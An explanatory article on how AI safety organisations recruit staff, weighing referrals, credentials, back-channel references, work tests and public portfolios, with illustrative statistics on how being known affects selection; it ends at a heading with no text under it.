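# Credentials, referrals and personal networks in AI safety hiring

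## How AI safety organisations find and choose staff

AI safety is the work of preventing severe harm from advanced AI systems, including the loss of human control over them. Few people do it full-time, and many of them know one another. Employers often hire people a staff member has worked with, or whose university, last employer or training programme they trust. Some people in the field think a colleague's first-hand knowledge of a candidate is the best evidence available in such a small field. Others think that skill determines who gets hired anyway, or that the practice excludes able people and narrows the range of ideas in the field.

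### The employers and the jobs

AI companies have safety teams, such as the AGI Safety and Alignment Team at Google DeepMind (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most of what people can do). Research non-profits also do technical work. METR, for example, measures what AI systems can do on their own, and Redwood Research studies how to keep untrustworthy systems under control. Policy groups such as the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) in London study how governments and companies should manage the technology. Governments have their own institutes, including the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Philanthropic funders pay for much of the non-profit work and employ staff to choose the grants.

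Researchers and engineers fill the technical posts, and their work overlaps. At Anthropic, engineers do a good deal of research and researchers a good deal of engineering. Policy staff write memos, meet officials and explain technical matters to people without technical training. Operations staff handle money, contracts, events and recruitment. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), a survey of what the field has published about its hiring, reports that organisations can usually find finance and legal staff outside the field. For programme or talent management, it reports, they tend to want context, meaning familiarity with the field's ideas, people, organisations and vocabulary, and so they tend to hire from within the field. Some government posts have formal requirements that a referral cannot waive, such as citizenship, a security clearance or a law degree.

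Nobody has a reliable headcount of the AI safety field for 2026. An organisation-by-organisation count in September 2025 found about 1,100 full-time workers, roughly 600 in technical work and 500 in policy, advocacy and other work. That figure leaves out people who do safety research under another name, many of them in universities, and it rests partly on guesses about how many staff at broader institutes work on safety. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, reckoned that the AI companies' safety staff might fit on a single transatlantic flight. Many more people are trying to enter the field. Fellowships are temporary, mentored research or policy placements that often lead to a job, and *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* puts the number of fellows due to finish research programmes in 2026 at 2,000 to 2,500, roughly twice the whole field's 2025 headcount.

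### Why so many of them know each other

Two communities supplied much of the field's early staff and still shape it. Effective altruism, a philanthropic movement whose members try to put money and careers where they will do the most good, took up the risks of AI early. The rationalist community grew up around writing on how to reason well, much of it by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who also founded one of the first AI safety institutes. Many safety researchers publish and argue on its forum, LessWrong. The EA Forum serves the same purpose for effective altruists and also carries job adverts. Recruiters use EA Global, effective altruism's conference series. In 2026, MATS invited would-be applicants to talk to the dozen or more employees it was sending to the San Francisco conference.

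MATS (originally ML Alignment & Theory Scholars) is the best-known fellowship. It pairs early-career researchers with mentors from AI companies and non-profits, and MATS says 75% of its pre-2026 alumni now work in the field. BlueDot Impact runs introductory courses on AI safety. 80,000 Hours, a careers non-profit, publishes advice, runs a job board and headhunts for employers. Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until late 2025, is the largest funder and probably supplies well over half of all philanthropic money for AI safety. It expected to allocate around $1 billion across AI safety and catastrophic biological risk in 2026 (Coefficient Giving, 2026).

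These organisations draw on the same people. Someone may take a BlueDot course, spend a summer at MATS under a mentor from Redwood Research, post the results on LessWrong, and then apply to a non-profit that Coefficient Giving funds. By then, a fair number of possible employers have met them or read their work. MATS's *Summer 2026* programme alone planned for 120 fellows and 100 mentors, the latter equal in number to about a tenth of the field's 2025 headcount.

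AI safety is a small field concentrated in a few cities, so an employer usually knows someone who knows the candidate. *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, an article in Transformer, whose main funder is Coefficient Giving, describes funders and researchers who live and work in the same handful of buildings, chiefly in London and the San Francisco Bay Area. A Bay Area safety researcher without close friends, former colleagues or partners elsewhere in the field would be hard to find. According to the article, METR's staff include people who came from the AI companies, Coefficient Giving and 80,000 Hours. Transformer acknowledges that such ties are not unique to AI safety, since academics also often marry each other and then struggle to find two jobs in the same place.

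### One application, from advert to offer

Suppose a software engineer wants to move into AI safety and has no friends there.

The engineer first has to learn that a job exists. In an open round, the employer advertises the job and anyone may apply, so a job board is enough to find it. 80,000 Hours' *Our top tips for becoming a better applicant* (2026) reports that the organisation's own board lists more than three thousand new jobs a year across several areas, including AI safety. In a closed round, only people put forward by the organisation or its contacts can compete, and the engineer may never hear of it. An employer can also advertise and use its contacts at the same time. In Coefficient Giving's *Our Approach to Recruiting a Strong Team* (2026), the funder's recruiting lead lists job boards, headhunting on LinkedIn, and asking a circle of well-connected people for names. The funder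 pays $5,000 to anyone, employee or not, who refers the person eventually hired. Its recruiters also went to conferences in Nigeria, Mexico, Brazil and India in 2025 to meet people outside that circle, and they read CVs that strangers send in when no post is open.

Organisations without recruiters can use another organisation's contacts. De Santis (2026) reported that the headhunters at 80,000 Hours ran 187 searches for 79 organisations in one quarter, using a database of more than 16,000 candidates, but roughly half of the people eventually hired had never been in the database.

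The first screen comes next, and most applications are rejected there. In 80,000 Hours' *How to become a better applicant in one week*, a writer who had worked on seven hiring rounds described the latest, which drew just under 800 applicants. Two colleagues divided the applications and had a week to read them alongside their other work, which left less than five minutes per person. They could grade only a few dozen work tests, so they had to reject more than 90% of the applicants. The writer explained that a reader in that position needs "a strong reason to say yes or any reason to say no".

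One such reason to say yes is a referral, which here means a recommendation from someone the employer knows that brings a candidate to its attention or gets them past a first screen. Referrals carried weight with this reader because the people making them were risking their own credibility. A recommendation from a stranger also helped if the stranger worked on the same problems. The engineer has neither, and must stand out through relevant experience, a memorable project or a sharp answer. Some people do get through that way. A member of staff recruiting for Coefficient Giving in 2026 wrote that lots of its employees, the writer included, had applied through the careers page, and that nobody needed a call with the team to be noticed. The odds can be much longer than in the round of 800, though. GovAI's *Hiring Specialist* advert gives applicants a sample of the puzzles they would face, which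 is to find the best 30 candidates among 15,000 applications.

Credentials also matter most at this stage, when the reader has seen none of the applicant's work. A credential is a degree, past employer or completed programme taken as a sign of ability. Employers differ in how much they say they care about credentials. Anthropic tells applicants on its careers page, *Shape how AI meets the world*, that what they can do matters more than where they learned it. About half of its technical staff had no previous experience of machine learning, and about half have PhDs. Epoch AI anonymises parts of applications for reviewers where possible, according to its *Our Hiring Process*.

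Employers also use the screen to find out whether the applicant cares about reducing risks from AI. They usually call this "mission alignment", though "mission commitment" is a clearer name. Google DeepMind's safety team warns that it is especially hard to judge from a CV, and asks people with no relevant job history to explain in a note why they want to change direction. Constellation, which runs programmes and a shared workspace for the field, uses an early conversation to discuss the candidate's background and interest in AI safety. Some employers use rougher signs. *New talent is coming to AI safety* is based on interviews with experienced professionals trying to enter the field and with people who hire for it. Five interviewees on the hiring side described screening questions about which events a candidate had attended, which programmes they had completed and how fluently they used the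 field's vocabulary. The engineer could care a great deal about AI risk and still do badly on all of those. Employers can take a completed fellowship as a sign of both ability and commitment.

Many organisations then give the remaining applicants a work test, a short task resembling the job. At Coefficient Giving it might take five hours. Candidates receive an honorarium, and the graders do not know whose test they are reading. Epoch AI sets its test after the interviews, pays candidates for the five to ten hours it takes, and also grades it anonymously. Connections help least at this stage, though they can still matter slightly. Coefficient Giving sometimes lets people skip ahead based on a test they took in an earlier round, and someone who knows the field's debates well will find a task about them easier. The AI companies rely more on live assessment. Google DeepMind's team holds a short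 screening interview and then about four longer ones, and it allows AI coding agents in all the engineering interviews.

At the interview stage, interviewers again know who the candidate is. They may have read the candidate's posts or met them at a conference, and an ordinary conversation does nothing to remove that influence. Interviewers also test background knowledge of the organisation and its work. 80,000 Hours' *High-impact roles hire differently. Here’s what you need to know* cites a question its writer has encountered, "What do you think we're doing wrong?", which is much easier to answer for someone who has heard insiders complain. The writer also recalls an editing job at Coefficient Giving in 2025 for which several applicants professed excitement about areas the funder had not supported since 2017, or had never supported, which the team took as a red flag.

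Employers usually check references, which are assessments by people who have worked with the candidate, late in the hiring process. Coefficient Giving checks them after the interviews and before the offer, while MATS uses them alongside coding tests, work tests and interviews to choose fellows. An engineer from outside the field will name former managers whom nobody at the organisation has heard of, whereas an applicant from inside it will name people the employer already trusts. The employer may also seek a back-channel reference, from someone the candidate did not name. In late 2025, MATS Research interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders and found that the dominant signal in hiring was experience of working with someone or a trusted colleague's endorsement. It attributed this to a shortage of people able to supervise. Concern about reputation can also keep candidates from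 speaking openly. One person interviewed for *New talent is coming to AI safety* held back criticism of a hiring process because the organisation also served as a reference and was in close touch with other possible employers.

Some employers add a trial before deciding whether to make an offer. METR's *Careers* page mentions a trial of about two days, in person and usually paid. A fellowship is in effect a much longer trial, in which a mentor observes the fellow for three months or more. Google DeepMind's team says its hiring process usually takes at least a couple of months. *New talent is coming to AI safety* describes a senior professional who went through eight stages in eight months for a post managing a small team.

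Organisations in this field pass good candidates on to each other, so an engineer rejected in the final round may start the next application with a referral. For example, a writer for 80,000 Hours was rejected in 2018 by what was then Open Philanthropy, whose staff referred them to the Centre for Effective Altruism, which hired them.

### Four ways a connection can help

People who argue about "network hiring" often run together four different things.

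One way personal networks help candidates is by letting them hear about jobs. A friend forwards an advert or mentions that a team is about to grow. The friend doesn't judge the candidate, and the employer may never know it happened. People without such friends are at a disadvantage, but an employer can remove most of it by advertising widely and keeping applications open long enough.

Letting a candidate past a screen is a larger favour. 80,000 Hours' *How to actually get a job* describes meeting an acquaintance who has the power to hire as close to going straight to an interview. The candidate must still do well afterwards. In the round of 800, fewer than one applicant in ten got past the first reading, so a referral that guaranteed a place in the next stage would have made an average applicant more than ten times as likely to reach it, before anyone had seen any work. Real referrals don't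 guarantee a place, and the people who get them may already be better than average, so the true advantage is probably smaller.

A personal recommendation adds information, because it comes from someone who has watched the candidate work. Its value depends on how closely that person watched, whom they are comparing the candidate with, and whether they would say so if the work had been poor. A candidate from outside the field can also have excellent recommendations, but the employer has less idea how to interpret them.

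Last, an employer may hire someone because of a friendship that is no evidence of how well they would do the work, which is what most people mean by favouritism. A fair test is whether the employer would have made the same choice about a stranger with the same evidence in their favour. Outsiders can seldom apply this test, because friends in this field are so often former colleagues too. Alex Altair, an independent researcher who was vetting applicants for a new team, told Transformer that with someone he already knew "it's just so much easier", whereas he had to vet a random applicant. He might have had years of evidence about the people he knew, but he might also have scrutinised them less.

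Hiring statistics rarely separate the different ways people get jobs through connections. 80,000 Hours says that around 30–50% of jobs in general are found through connections, but that figure includes both people who were forwarded an advert and people who were given a job by a friend, with no breakdown between them.

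## The case for hiring people whose work insiders know

A safety organisation can have money and hundreds of applicants and still fail to fill a post for months. MATS Research's interviewees in late 2025 blamed a shortage of senior researchers. Each senior researcher can mentor only a few juniors well, and an organisation that grows too fast overloads its senior staff. A weak hire takes up some of their mentoring time. Managers therefore want people who can choose their own research questions and work with little help from the start.

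An employer can't easily see those qualities from outside. A degree shows that someone passed exams, and a paper with six authors doesn't show which of them had the idea. Someone who worked on a project with the candidate for a year knows whether the candidate noticed when an experiment wasn't working. The interviewees therefore ranked first-hand knowledge, their own or a trusted colleague's, above credentials, interviews and even publications.

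They gave academic letters little weight because, as one put it, "every professor says their students are brilliant". They wanted references from people whose standards they already knew. Several also thought that AI was making judgement matter more. Experienced engineers notice when an AI agent has designed something badly, while junior ones often accept the code and leave others to rewrite it. The organisations expected that within two to five years they would need fewer junior people for technical execution and more people with "research taste", the ability to pick promising directions, which is very hard to show on a CV.

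AI companies take the same preference further for some jobs. To build safety measures into their products, they mostly transfer engineers from other teams, who already know the company's systems.

The interviews are good evidence of what managers say they value, but they don't show that the people hired this way did better work. MATS Research calls its report a synthesis of impressions, chose the organisations from its own knowledge of the field, and spoke to fewer people in governance than in technical work. It also runs a fellowship that appeals to employers because mentors get to watch the fellows. Some larger organisations could have supervised more people and lacked only approved headcount. The interviewees also said that three months was often too short to tell an independent researcher from one who does well under close supervision, and if so, a recommendation from somebody who met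 the candidate at two conferences is worth very little.

### References from people who know both sides

*Some surprising hiring practices I follow* (Hutchinson, 2025) makes the fullest argument for asking around about candidates. Michelle Hutchinson, who has hired staff and assessed grants in effective altruism for more than ten years, notes that customs differ widely between sectors. Large companies and local councils often confirm only a job title and dates. This avoids disputes and, Hutchinson grants, can limit nepotism and stop a manager from threatening someone with a bad reference. But a start-up's survival can depend on one early hire, so a mediocre employee is a greater risk there than at a council.

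The size of the field matters too. A recruiter of senior legal executives works with a small pool of people and can usually find someone who has worked with a given candidate. That person has a reason to be honest because they will deal with the recruiter again. Hutchinson thinks small fields in general can use references in this way.

The ideal referee has worked with both the candidate and the person hiring. Having worked with the referee, Hutchinson has a fair idea of how good they are at the skill being assessed and how readily they praise people. "Very good" from a referee who rarely praises anyone may be stronger evidence than "outstanding" from one who praises everyone.

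Such referees often have a conflict of interest. People who have worked together closely tend to like each other, and a researcher gains some prestige if a labmate wins a grant for their lab. Hutchinson would still ask them, but give their answers less weight the more serious the conflict looks. One of Hutchinson's former employers barred departing staff from helping to choose their replacements, in case they favoured people like themselves. Hutchinson found this "kind of crazy", since nobody knew more about the job than they did.

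An employer can usefully discount a biased reference only if they can estimate the bias. Someone who has worked with the referee for years is well placed to estimate it, but may also be the referee's friend and share the same blind spots. An employer who wants Hutchinson's kind of evidence has to accept some of that risk.

### Looking for people who don't apply

Networks can also find candidates whom no advert would reach. According to an internal memo published by SaferAI, a non-profit that works on managing AI risks, the organisation had usually written an advert, publicised it a little and chosen the best applicant. The memo describes this approach as unlikely to find the best person for a job, because that person probably wouldn't apply.

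The memo tells staff to go through their own contacts and to ask MATS, Constellation, 80,000 Hours and similar organizations for shortlists. It recommends asking on a call or over coffee, because people answering an email don't stop to think of names. Staff should ask about a specific skill, such as which of the researchers someone has worked with is best at picking out the most strategic questions. "Who is the best risk modelling researcher you know?" is too vague. Staff should then ask each person named for more names. The author had doubted that this snowball method would work, but found that many people who didn't want the job would spend time suggesting others.

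Some of this comes from *How to hire*, advice to start-up founders by Sam Altman, who now runs OpenAI. Hutchinson recommends it as well. Altman says friends and friends of friends are the best source of candidates he has seen, by a factor of at least ten. He also warns that one bad hire, left in place for long, can kill a company. These are his impressions as an investor, and he gives no data for them. The essay also tells founders to hire people they like, and cites a test of whether you would come into the office on a Sunday to spend time with the person. Liking someone is a much weaker reason to hire them than having seen their work, and the two are easy to confuse in a network of friends.

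SaferAI's memo covers how to find candidates and leaves assessing them to a later stage. An organisation could follow all of it and still give every candidate the same anonymous work test. People its staff never think of would not be invited, but this matters less if the organisation also advertises the job.

### Why written applications carry less information

People who favour networks can also point out that the alternative, screening open applications, has got worse. One organisation received 670 applications for a single special-projects post. Reported time spent on each CV ranges from 30 seconds to about five minutes, so reading 670 would take between five and a half and 56 hours. One hiring manager routinely found at least 20 people per round who looked qualified to go straight to the next stage, but such candidates are hard to tell apart on paper.

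Hiring teams report a growing problem with AI-written applications and CVs that match the job advert too closely to be credible. One recruiter spoke to applicants who couldn't discuss the experience listed on their CVs. At another organisation, candidates with impressive operations backgrounds did surprisingly badly in work trials, while someone with a less obvious background excelled.

Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, measured the effect of AI on written applications at Freelancer.com, where freelancers bid for small jobs with a price and a short proposal. They used 2.7 million applications to about 61,000 coding jobs, which had budgets of $30 to $250 and were posted between January 2021 and July 2024. A language model graded proposals on nine criteria, most of them about how closely the writer had engaged with the particular job. They then estimated how much employers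 valued higher-graded proposals, counting only applications that the employer had probably looked at.

Before ChatGPT came out in November 2022, a proposal that was one standard deviation better tailored improved a freelancer's chances of being hired as much as cutting the price by $25.67. By the last months of the data, this had fallen to $14.85, while the equivalent value of a better reputation score on the site had risen from $27.96 to $46.24.

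Tailoring a proposal used to be a useful signal because it took effort. Freelancers who spent longer on an application wrote more specific proposals and, if hired, were more likely to finish the job with a five-star rating. Among proposals written with the site's own AI tool, those that took longer were less tailored. After ChatGPT's release, tailoring no longer predicted a five-star rating. Meanwhile, the average number of applications per job rose from 29 to 63.

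Galdin and Silbert also modeled the market as it was before ChatGPT and simulated what would happen if written proposals carried no information. In the simulation, employers hired the most able fifth of freelancers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often.

Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, looked at 5.8 million bids on the same site in the months around the launch of its AI writing tool. After the launch, the link between a tailored letter and hearing back from the employer weakened by 52%, while the link between reputation and hearing back grew 22% stronger. Good tailoring also counted for 36% less in letters from freelancers who didn't use the tool, presumably because employers couldn't be sure who had written their own letters. Cui, Dias and Ye found no change in the overall amount of hiring, but they warn that a shift towards reputation may favour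 established workers over newcomers.

These results support the claim that applications have lost information, but they give less support to the idea that reputation can replace it. In Galdin and Silbert's estimates, everything else the employer could observe, including reputation, explained only about 3% of the variation in ability. A star rating from strangers is much cruder than a former supervisor's account of a year's work, and a two-minute bid for a $100 job is very different from an application to METR. Still, employers who can no longer trust one signal may rely on another because it is available, whether or not it predicts ability.

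### How a known candidate wins without prejudice

Suppose an employer has two pools of candidates with the same average ability and the same spread of ability. Staff have worked with everyone in the first pool and know the second only from their applications. The employer scores each candidate, and the scores correlate with true ability at r = 0.7 in the first pool and r = 0.35 in the second. These numbers are illustrative.

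The best estimate of a candidate's ability is their score times r, the correlation between score and ability, with both measured in standard deviations from the average. If r is 0.7 for a known candidate and 0.35 for a stranger, a score of 2 gives the known candidate an expected ability of 1.4 and the stranger 0.7, because more of the stranger's high score is probably luck. For an expected ability of at least 1, a known candidate needs a score of about 1.43, which 7.7% of people reach in a normal distribution. A stranger needs 2.86, which 0.2% reach.

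| Expected ability required (standard deviations above average) | Known candidates who pass (r = 0.7) | Strangers who pass (r = 0.35) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 24% | 7.7% |
| 1 | 7.7% | 0.2% |

About 16% of each pool really are at least one standard deviation above average, so the employer overlooks many able people in both pools, but far more among the strangers. Known candidates pass 36 times as often, even though nobody in the example prefers friends. This advantage grows as the bar rises, so it should be largest in the very selective organisations that MATS Research describes. Being known doesn't help weak candidates, because a bad score is more believable when it comes from someone who has watched them work.

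The idea comes from Aigner and Cain's *Statistical Theories of Discrimination in Labor Markets* (1977), which tried to explain pay gaps between black and white workers and between men and women in the United States. In their model, a test score equals true skill plus a random error. The employer's best guess of a person's skill is a weighted average of that person's score and their group's average, with a weight of r² on the person's score. In the example above, that weight is 49% for known candidates and 12% for strangers. Aigner and Cain credit the version with a hiring threshold to the psychologist R. L. Thorndike. In their extreme case, the test is perfect for one group and useless for the other, so an employer who sets the bar at average ability hires half of the first group and nobody from the second.

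Aigner and Cain also considered employers who dislike risk. With the correlations used here, a known candidate with an expected ability of 1 has about an 8% chance of being below average, while a stranger with the same expected ability has about a 14% chance. A risk-averse employer would therefore choose the known candidate. Aigner and Cain doubted that this effect was large in the economy as a whole, partly because a big firm can spread the risk over many hires. A non-profit with eight staff makes too few hires to do the same.

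The size of the two pools can change the result. Suppose staff knew 20 of the 670 applicants for the special-projects post. On these numbers, about 1.5 of the 20 and 1.4 of the 650 strangers would clear the bar. An employer who considered only its contacts would avoid reading 650 applications but miss nearly half of the good prospects.

Real recommendations may also be much less accurate than the assumed 0.7, and studies of how referred workers perform are a better guide than the arithmetic. Employers can also get better signals from strangers. Aigner and Cain expected that a large penalty on one group would create demand for tests that assess that group more accurately. Similarly, some of the people MATS Research interviewed wanted standard evaluations from mentors and four-week work trials, which would let them assess four or five times as many people as a fellowship does.

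Aigner and Cain counted a difference in average pay between equally able groups as economic discrimination, whatever the employer's motives. In AI safety hiring, the people at a disadvantage are those whom nobody in the field has worked with yet.

### Elite institutions and senior posts

A famous university or employer can stand in for a colleague's recommendation. In a 2022 debate among effective altruists, defenders of choosing people from elite institutions argued that these places had already selected for intellectual ability, problem-solving and self-motivation. They thought this most useful for senior and founding posts, including the founders of new AI research labs. They reasoned that the first few people often determine whether an organisation succeeds, that the best candidates may be many times more productive than the typical one, and that founders benefit from rich and influential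 contacts.

The same people conceded that elite selection doesn't pick out altruism, initiative or a willingness to take risks, and that it misses people who never had access to elite institutions. They advised against it for entry-level jobs, where they thought differences in competence mattered less and people from other backgrounds most needed the experience.

One critic thought a candidate's university should count for more in junior hiring than in senior hiring. An employer knows little about a 22-year-old beyond the degree, so the university's selection adds something. By mid-career a candidate has completed projects, and former managers can describe them, so the university should hardly matter. This seems a better argument than the opposite view, since a credential is useful only for what it adds to the evidence an employer already has. It leaves a case for considering prestige in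 senior hiring only when the candidate's earlier work is secret or hard for the employer to judge, or when the job depends on contacts.

A senior figure at Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, said in the same debate that they had seen no link between an elite background and success in its work tests or jobs, after screening perhaps 10,000 applicants for more than 50 posts. Nobody had analysed the data, though. When challenged, they counted 13 of 41 research and executive staff who had attended one of the world's top 25 universities, and admitted that this might undercut their point. Whether it does depends on what share of the applicants came from those universities.

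### Objections to back-channel references

Some people in the field object to employers asking about candidates without telling them. One experienced recruiter, commenting on Hutchinson's post, found such references very useful but worried that they were becoming more common, and now turns down most requests for them. Employers had asked the recruiter about people the recruiter was managing at the time. Those employees had already mentioned that they were looking for work, but if they hadn't, the enquiry could have revealed it to their boss. Refusing to comment can also harm a candidate. If a candidate left a job under a legal agreement not to criticise the other party, their former manager may be unable to comment or explain why, and the employer may take the silence as a bad sign.

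The recruiter's solution is to ask the employer to get the candidate's consent first. The employer probably gets less candid feedback as a result, since a candidate can steer it away from a hostile former manager. A hiring manual that Hutchinson recommends partly addresses this by having the employer tell candidates early on that it will want to speak to their boss after the interview. This encourages candidates to describe their record accurately, and the employer hears from someone they might not have picked.

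References can be biased even with consent. A referee may have a grudge, or may have seen the candidate only in a job that suited them badly, and a candidate who never hears the criticism can't answer it. Hutchinson would reply that employers should ask several people and weigh each one's motives. SaferAI's advice to ask about a specific skill should also help, because it's harder to turn a general dislike into a false account of how someone plans an experiment.

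Asking several people helps less than it seems to if they have talked to each other. Suppose one referee's opinion has a correlation of 0.5 with a candidate's ability. If ten such referees formed their views independently, their average opinion would have a correlation of about 0.88 with ability. If they had mostly picked up the same impression, so that their errors had a correlation of 0.8 with each other, the figure would be only 0.54. An employer who treated these as ten independent opinions would be far too confident. Shared impressions may be the more realistic assumption in a field where a few hundred people share offices and mentors and go to the same parties. The employer can ask each referee what they saw for themselves and ignore the rest, which may leave two useful references out of ten.

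The recruiter who turns down most of these requests said their best hires had almost always come through a well-designed process. The only big departures from it that went well involved people they had already worked with extensively. When asked, they agreed that this favoured hiring people one knows to be good, to some extent. They thought doing so probably lowers the risk of a bad hire, but also lowers the chance of an exceptional one, because any one person knows only a few of the possible candidates.

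They added that employers never find out how good their rejected applicants were. Another commenter suggested letting a small random share of rejected applicants through to the next round to see how they did, and the recruiter liked the idea. Someone else replied that the field is so small that you often see rejected applicants do good work elsewhere. That's true of the ones who stay, but an able applicant who gives up and goes back to their old profession leaves no such evidence.

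## The case that skill decides, whatever the connections

Some people who have both applied for AI safety jobs and filled them, including Marius Hobbhahn, think connections make little difference in the end. In late summer 2022, while doing a PhD in machine learning, Hobbhahn applied to five or six organisations working on AI safety. He reached the final stage at several but received no offers. He then founded Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, and by mid-November 2023 had run roughly 70 to 100 interviews that year. His *Experiences and learnings from both sides of the AI safety job market* (2023) concludes that hiring in the field was "fairly meritocratic overall".

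His own rejections helped convince him. When he felt an interview had gone badly, he was soon rejected, so the interviewers had probably noticed the same weaknesses. In one final interview he couldn't answer detailed questions about the alignment problem (how to get an AI system to pursue the goals people intend) and knew immediately that he had failed. He often knew the person who got the job instead. Before he found out who it was, he suspected a mistake or a well-connected rival, but afterwards he thought the organisation had chosen correctly.

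Interviewing others persuaded him that expertise is hard to fake. A well-chosen question soon exposes the limit of a candidate's knowledge, and he doubted that anyone could pass for a good machine-learning engineer for 60 minutes without being one. Most candidates were honest about their limits, and those who exaggerated faced interviewers with far more practice than they had. He allowed for some luck, since an employer has only a CV and three to ten hours of interviews to go on, but he thought skill differed between people much more than one person's performance varied from day to day.

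Hobbhahn's main advice was to "focus on getting good" and to publish something that proves it. He imagined two applicants for a job in interpretability, the study of what goes on inside AI models. Both have a decent background in machine learning, care about the mission and have interesting ideas, but one has also spent three months on an interpretability project and published the code and a report. Three months is short compared with the five or so years of education they share, but the project lets the employer judge that applicant's skill directly. It also shows that the applicant finishes things and probably enjoys the work. Hobbhahn granted that a network and practising coding puzzles for interviews each help a bit, but he wouldn't have put either first.

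Several people invited Hobbhahn to apply for a job or help with a project, and almost all of them mentioned one of his blog posts. If good work makes people known, many of those hired will be well connected even where employers judge only skill, so a count of how many had contacts can't by itself show favouritism.

### What employers have said since

More recent surveys of employers support much of the advice about public work. 80,000 Hours asked 38 leaders of organisations in the field whom they wanted to hire (*Survey results*, 2025). The leaders strongly urged applicants to show their work in public, through projects, blog posts, comments, videos or things built with AI. Several thought a BlueDot course or a fellowship could give enough context to someone who was talented or had one to three years' experience in a relevant skill, though not for technical research. One to three years' experience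 was also plenty for policy jobs. Leaders had trouble finding people with policy experience and people who could be great chiefs of staff.

80,000 Hours wrote this up to encourage job hunters and didn't say how many leaders held each view. BlueDot's *We asked 10+ AI safety orgs about their hiring needs* describes stricter requirements. The hiring managers it spoke to worked at organisations with fewer than 50 staff and wanted people who could lead work independently. Applicants could show this through years in a profession or "a few impressive projects", and they didn't need years in AI safety, which few people have. But BlueDot describes a research lead as a recognised expert with publications, and an engineer as someone who has shipped good code somewhere demanding, such as a large technology company. These requirements are stricter partly because BlueDot was mostly describing lead roles.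 BlueDot also says that employers see its own free 30-hour course as a strong signal of motivation, but it has an obvious interest in saying so.

BlueDot would ideally hire a policy lead with "a strong network in policy environments". Contacts are part of the skill for that job, because someone who can't get a memo to the right official can't do the work, so an employer can fairly test for contacts. Knowing people in government is different from knowing people at the hiring organisation, though the two groups may overlap in a city like Washington.

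### What the adverts require

An employer who cared only about skill would have no reason to require a degree, and the AI companies say they don't require one. OpenAI's *Interview guide* describes the company as "not credential-driven". Anthropic says plenty of its staff never went to college, and tells applicants to put any interesting independent research, thoughtful blog posts or open-source work at the top of their CV.

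The adverts for particular jobs are a little stricter. Anthropic's *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment Science* lists "formal certifications or education credentials" among the things candidates need not have, but it also requires a bachelor's degree in a related field "or equivalent experience". Google DeepMind's *Research Engineer, AGI Safety and Alignment* (2026) has a similar minimum, plus three years in software or machine learning and experience of working with research teams. OpenAI's *Researcher, Alignment* lists "a PhD or equivalent experience in research" as something that would make a candidate a good fit. DeepMind's *Senior Staff Research Scientist, Gemini Safety Post-Training* (2026), a much more senior post, requires a PhD or equivalent practical experience, at least six years in machine learning and at least one scientific publication.

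The words "or equivalent" keep all these jobs formally open to people without degrees. But whoever reads the application has to decide what counts as equivalent, often in the few minutes of a first reading. Applicants with a PhD meet the requirement in one line of their CV, while those without one have to persuade the reader that they have the equivalent.

Employers also differ in how much they care about a background in safety. OpenAI tells applicants for *Researcher, Agent Safety, Training and Evaluations* that they "don't need prior safety or alignment experience". The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) comes closest to Hobbhahn's advice. Its mid-2026 advert *Research Engineer/Research Scientist*, for a team studying how far anyone can still monitor AI models, names no degree. It requires a record of good, relevant work, "whether technical publications, blog posts, or other publicly visible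 contributions", and treats training through MATS or a similar programme as useful but optional for research scientists. A few months later, the institute was recruiting people to find weak points in AI companies' safeguards by attacking them. That advert, *Misuse Red Team*, lists peer-reviewed papers in top-tier conferences or journals among the signs of a good fit, but presents the list as examples.

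Anthropic says its fellowship doesn't require a PhD, machine learning experience or published papers, and that over 35% of past fellows joined the company full-time. OpenAI has run an even more open online contest with a full-time job as the prize. Its chief research officer told Inc. that the company expected self-taught builders to take part (*What leaders can learn from OpenAI's hiring challenge*).

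Adverts are weak evidence of how employers choose, because they list minimum requirements and don't describe the people hired. According to Built In's *This Anthropic Fellowship Offers $3,850 a Week*, applicants with related work history have a better chance of getting into Anthropic's fellowship, and professional references are part of the application. About half of Anthropic's technical staff have PhDs, but even that figure is hard to interpret without knowing how many of the applicants had one.

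### The applicants an interviewer never meets

Hobbhahn's evidence comes mainly from interviews and final rounds. As an applicant, he compared himself with winners he already knew, so they were insiders and he was at least partly one too. The comparison suggests that employers chose well between members of the same community, but it is very weak evidence that they were right to reject a stranger after a few minutes with a CV. He also judged their choices after learning who had won, when it is easy to find reasons for the result.

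In the first version of his post, Hobbhahn told people rejected without an interview that they clearly weren't good enough yet. Neel Nanda, who was selecting fellows for MATS, agreed with most of the post but replied that this felt false. He had screened a lot of CVs and found the process very noisy, with a constant temptation to favour credentials. His applicants also did a ten-hour work task, which revealed far more. He accepted many people who looked mediocre on paper and turned down many who looked good. Hobbhahn softened the sentence. The exchange suggests that employers can judge skill much better when they test for it than when they only read CVs.

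A weak first screen can reject the best applicants without the interviewers noticing. Suppose 800 people apply, the screen lets through the top 10%, and screening scores have a correlation of 0.3 with ability (an illustrative figure). Suppose also that the interviewers always hire the most able of the 80 people they meet. They would see no mistakes, yet the most able of the 800 applicants would have only about a 37% chance of reaching an interview. With a friend on the staff whose referral guaranteed an interview, the same person would be certain to get the job. Connections could therefore matter a great deal even when every interview is fair.

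Some interviews test skills that the job may hardly use. Hobbhahn found that some organisations asked general coding and maths questions, while others set problems from their own work. Harvard Career Services' *How to get and ace interviews at OpenAI* (2025) describes the company's coding questions as general software engineering and "very, very hard", and says a candidate needs to be "a coding machine". Practice probably helps more with questions like these than Hobbhahn's advice suggests, and people with more free time can practise more.

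He concedes that a network "helps a bit", and that bit may matter more than it sounds. He thought most technology companies working on AI safety received over 100 applications per post, and that a candidate among the five best would still probably be rejected. If five finalists are equally able and their interview scores differ only by luck, each has a 20% chance of getting the job. If one finalist's score rises by half a standard deviation because an interviewer knows and likes them, their chance rises to about 33%. Whoever won would still be good at the job, so nobody would have reason to think the process had failed.

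The leaders surveyed by 80,000 Hours advised applicants to publish their work, but also to attend events and get to know people, especially in Washington and when applying to organisations that host events. They may have meant only that applicants would learn about jobs and what employers need. But the managers interviewed by MATS Research ranked having worked with a candidate above publications, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that good public work is enough.

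### Who can produce public work

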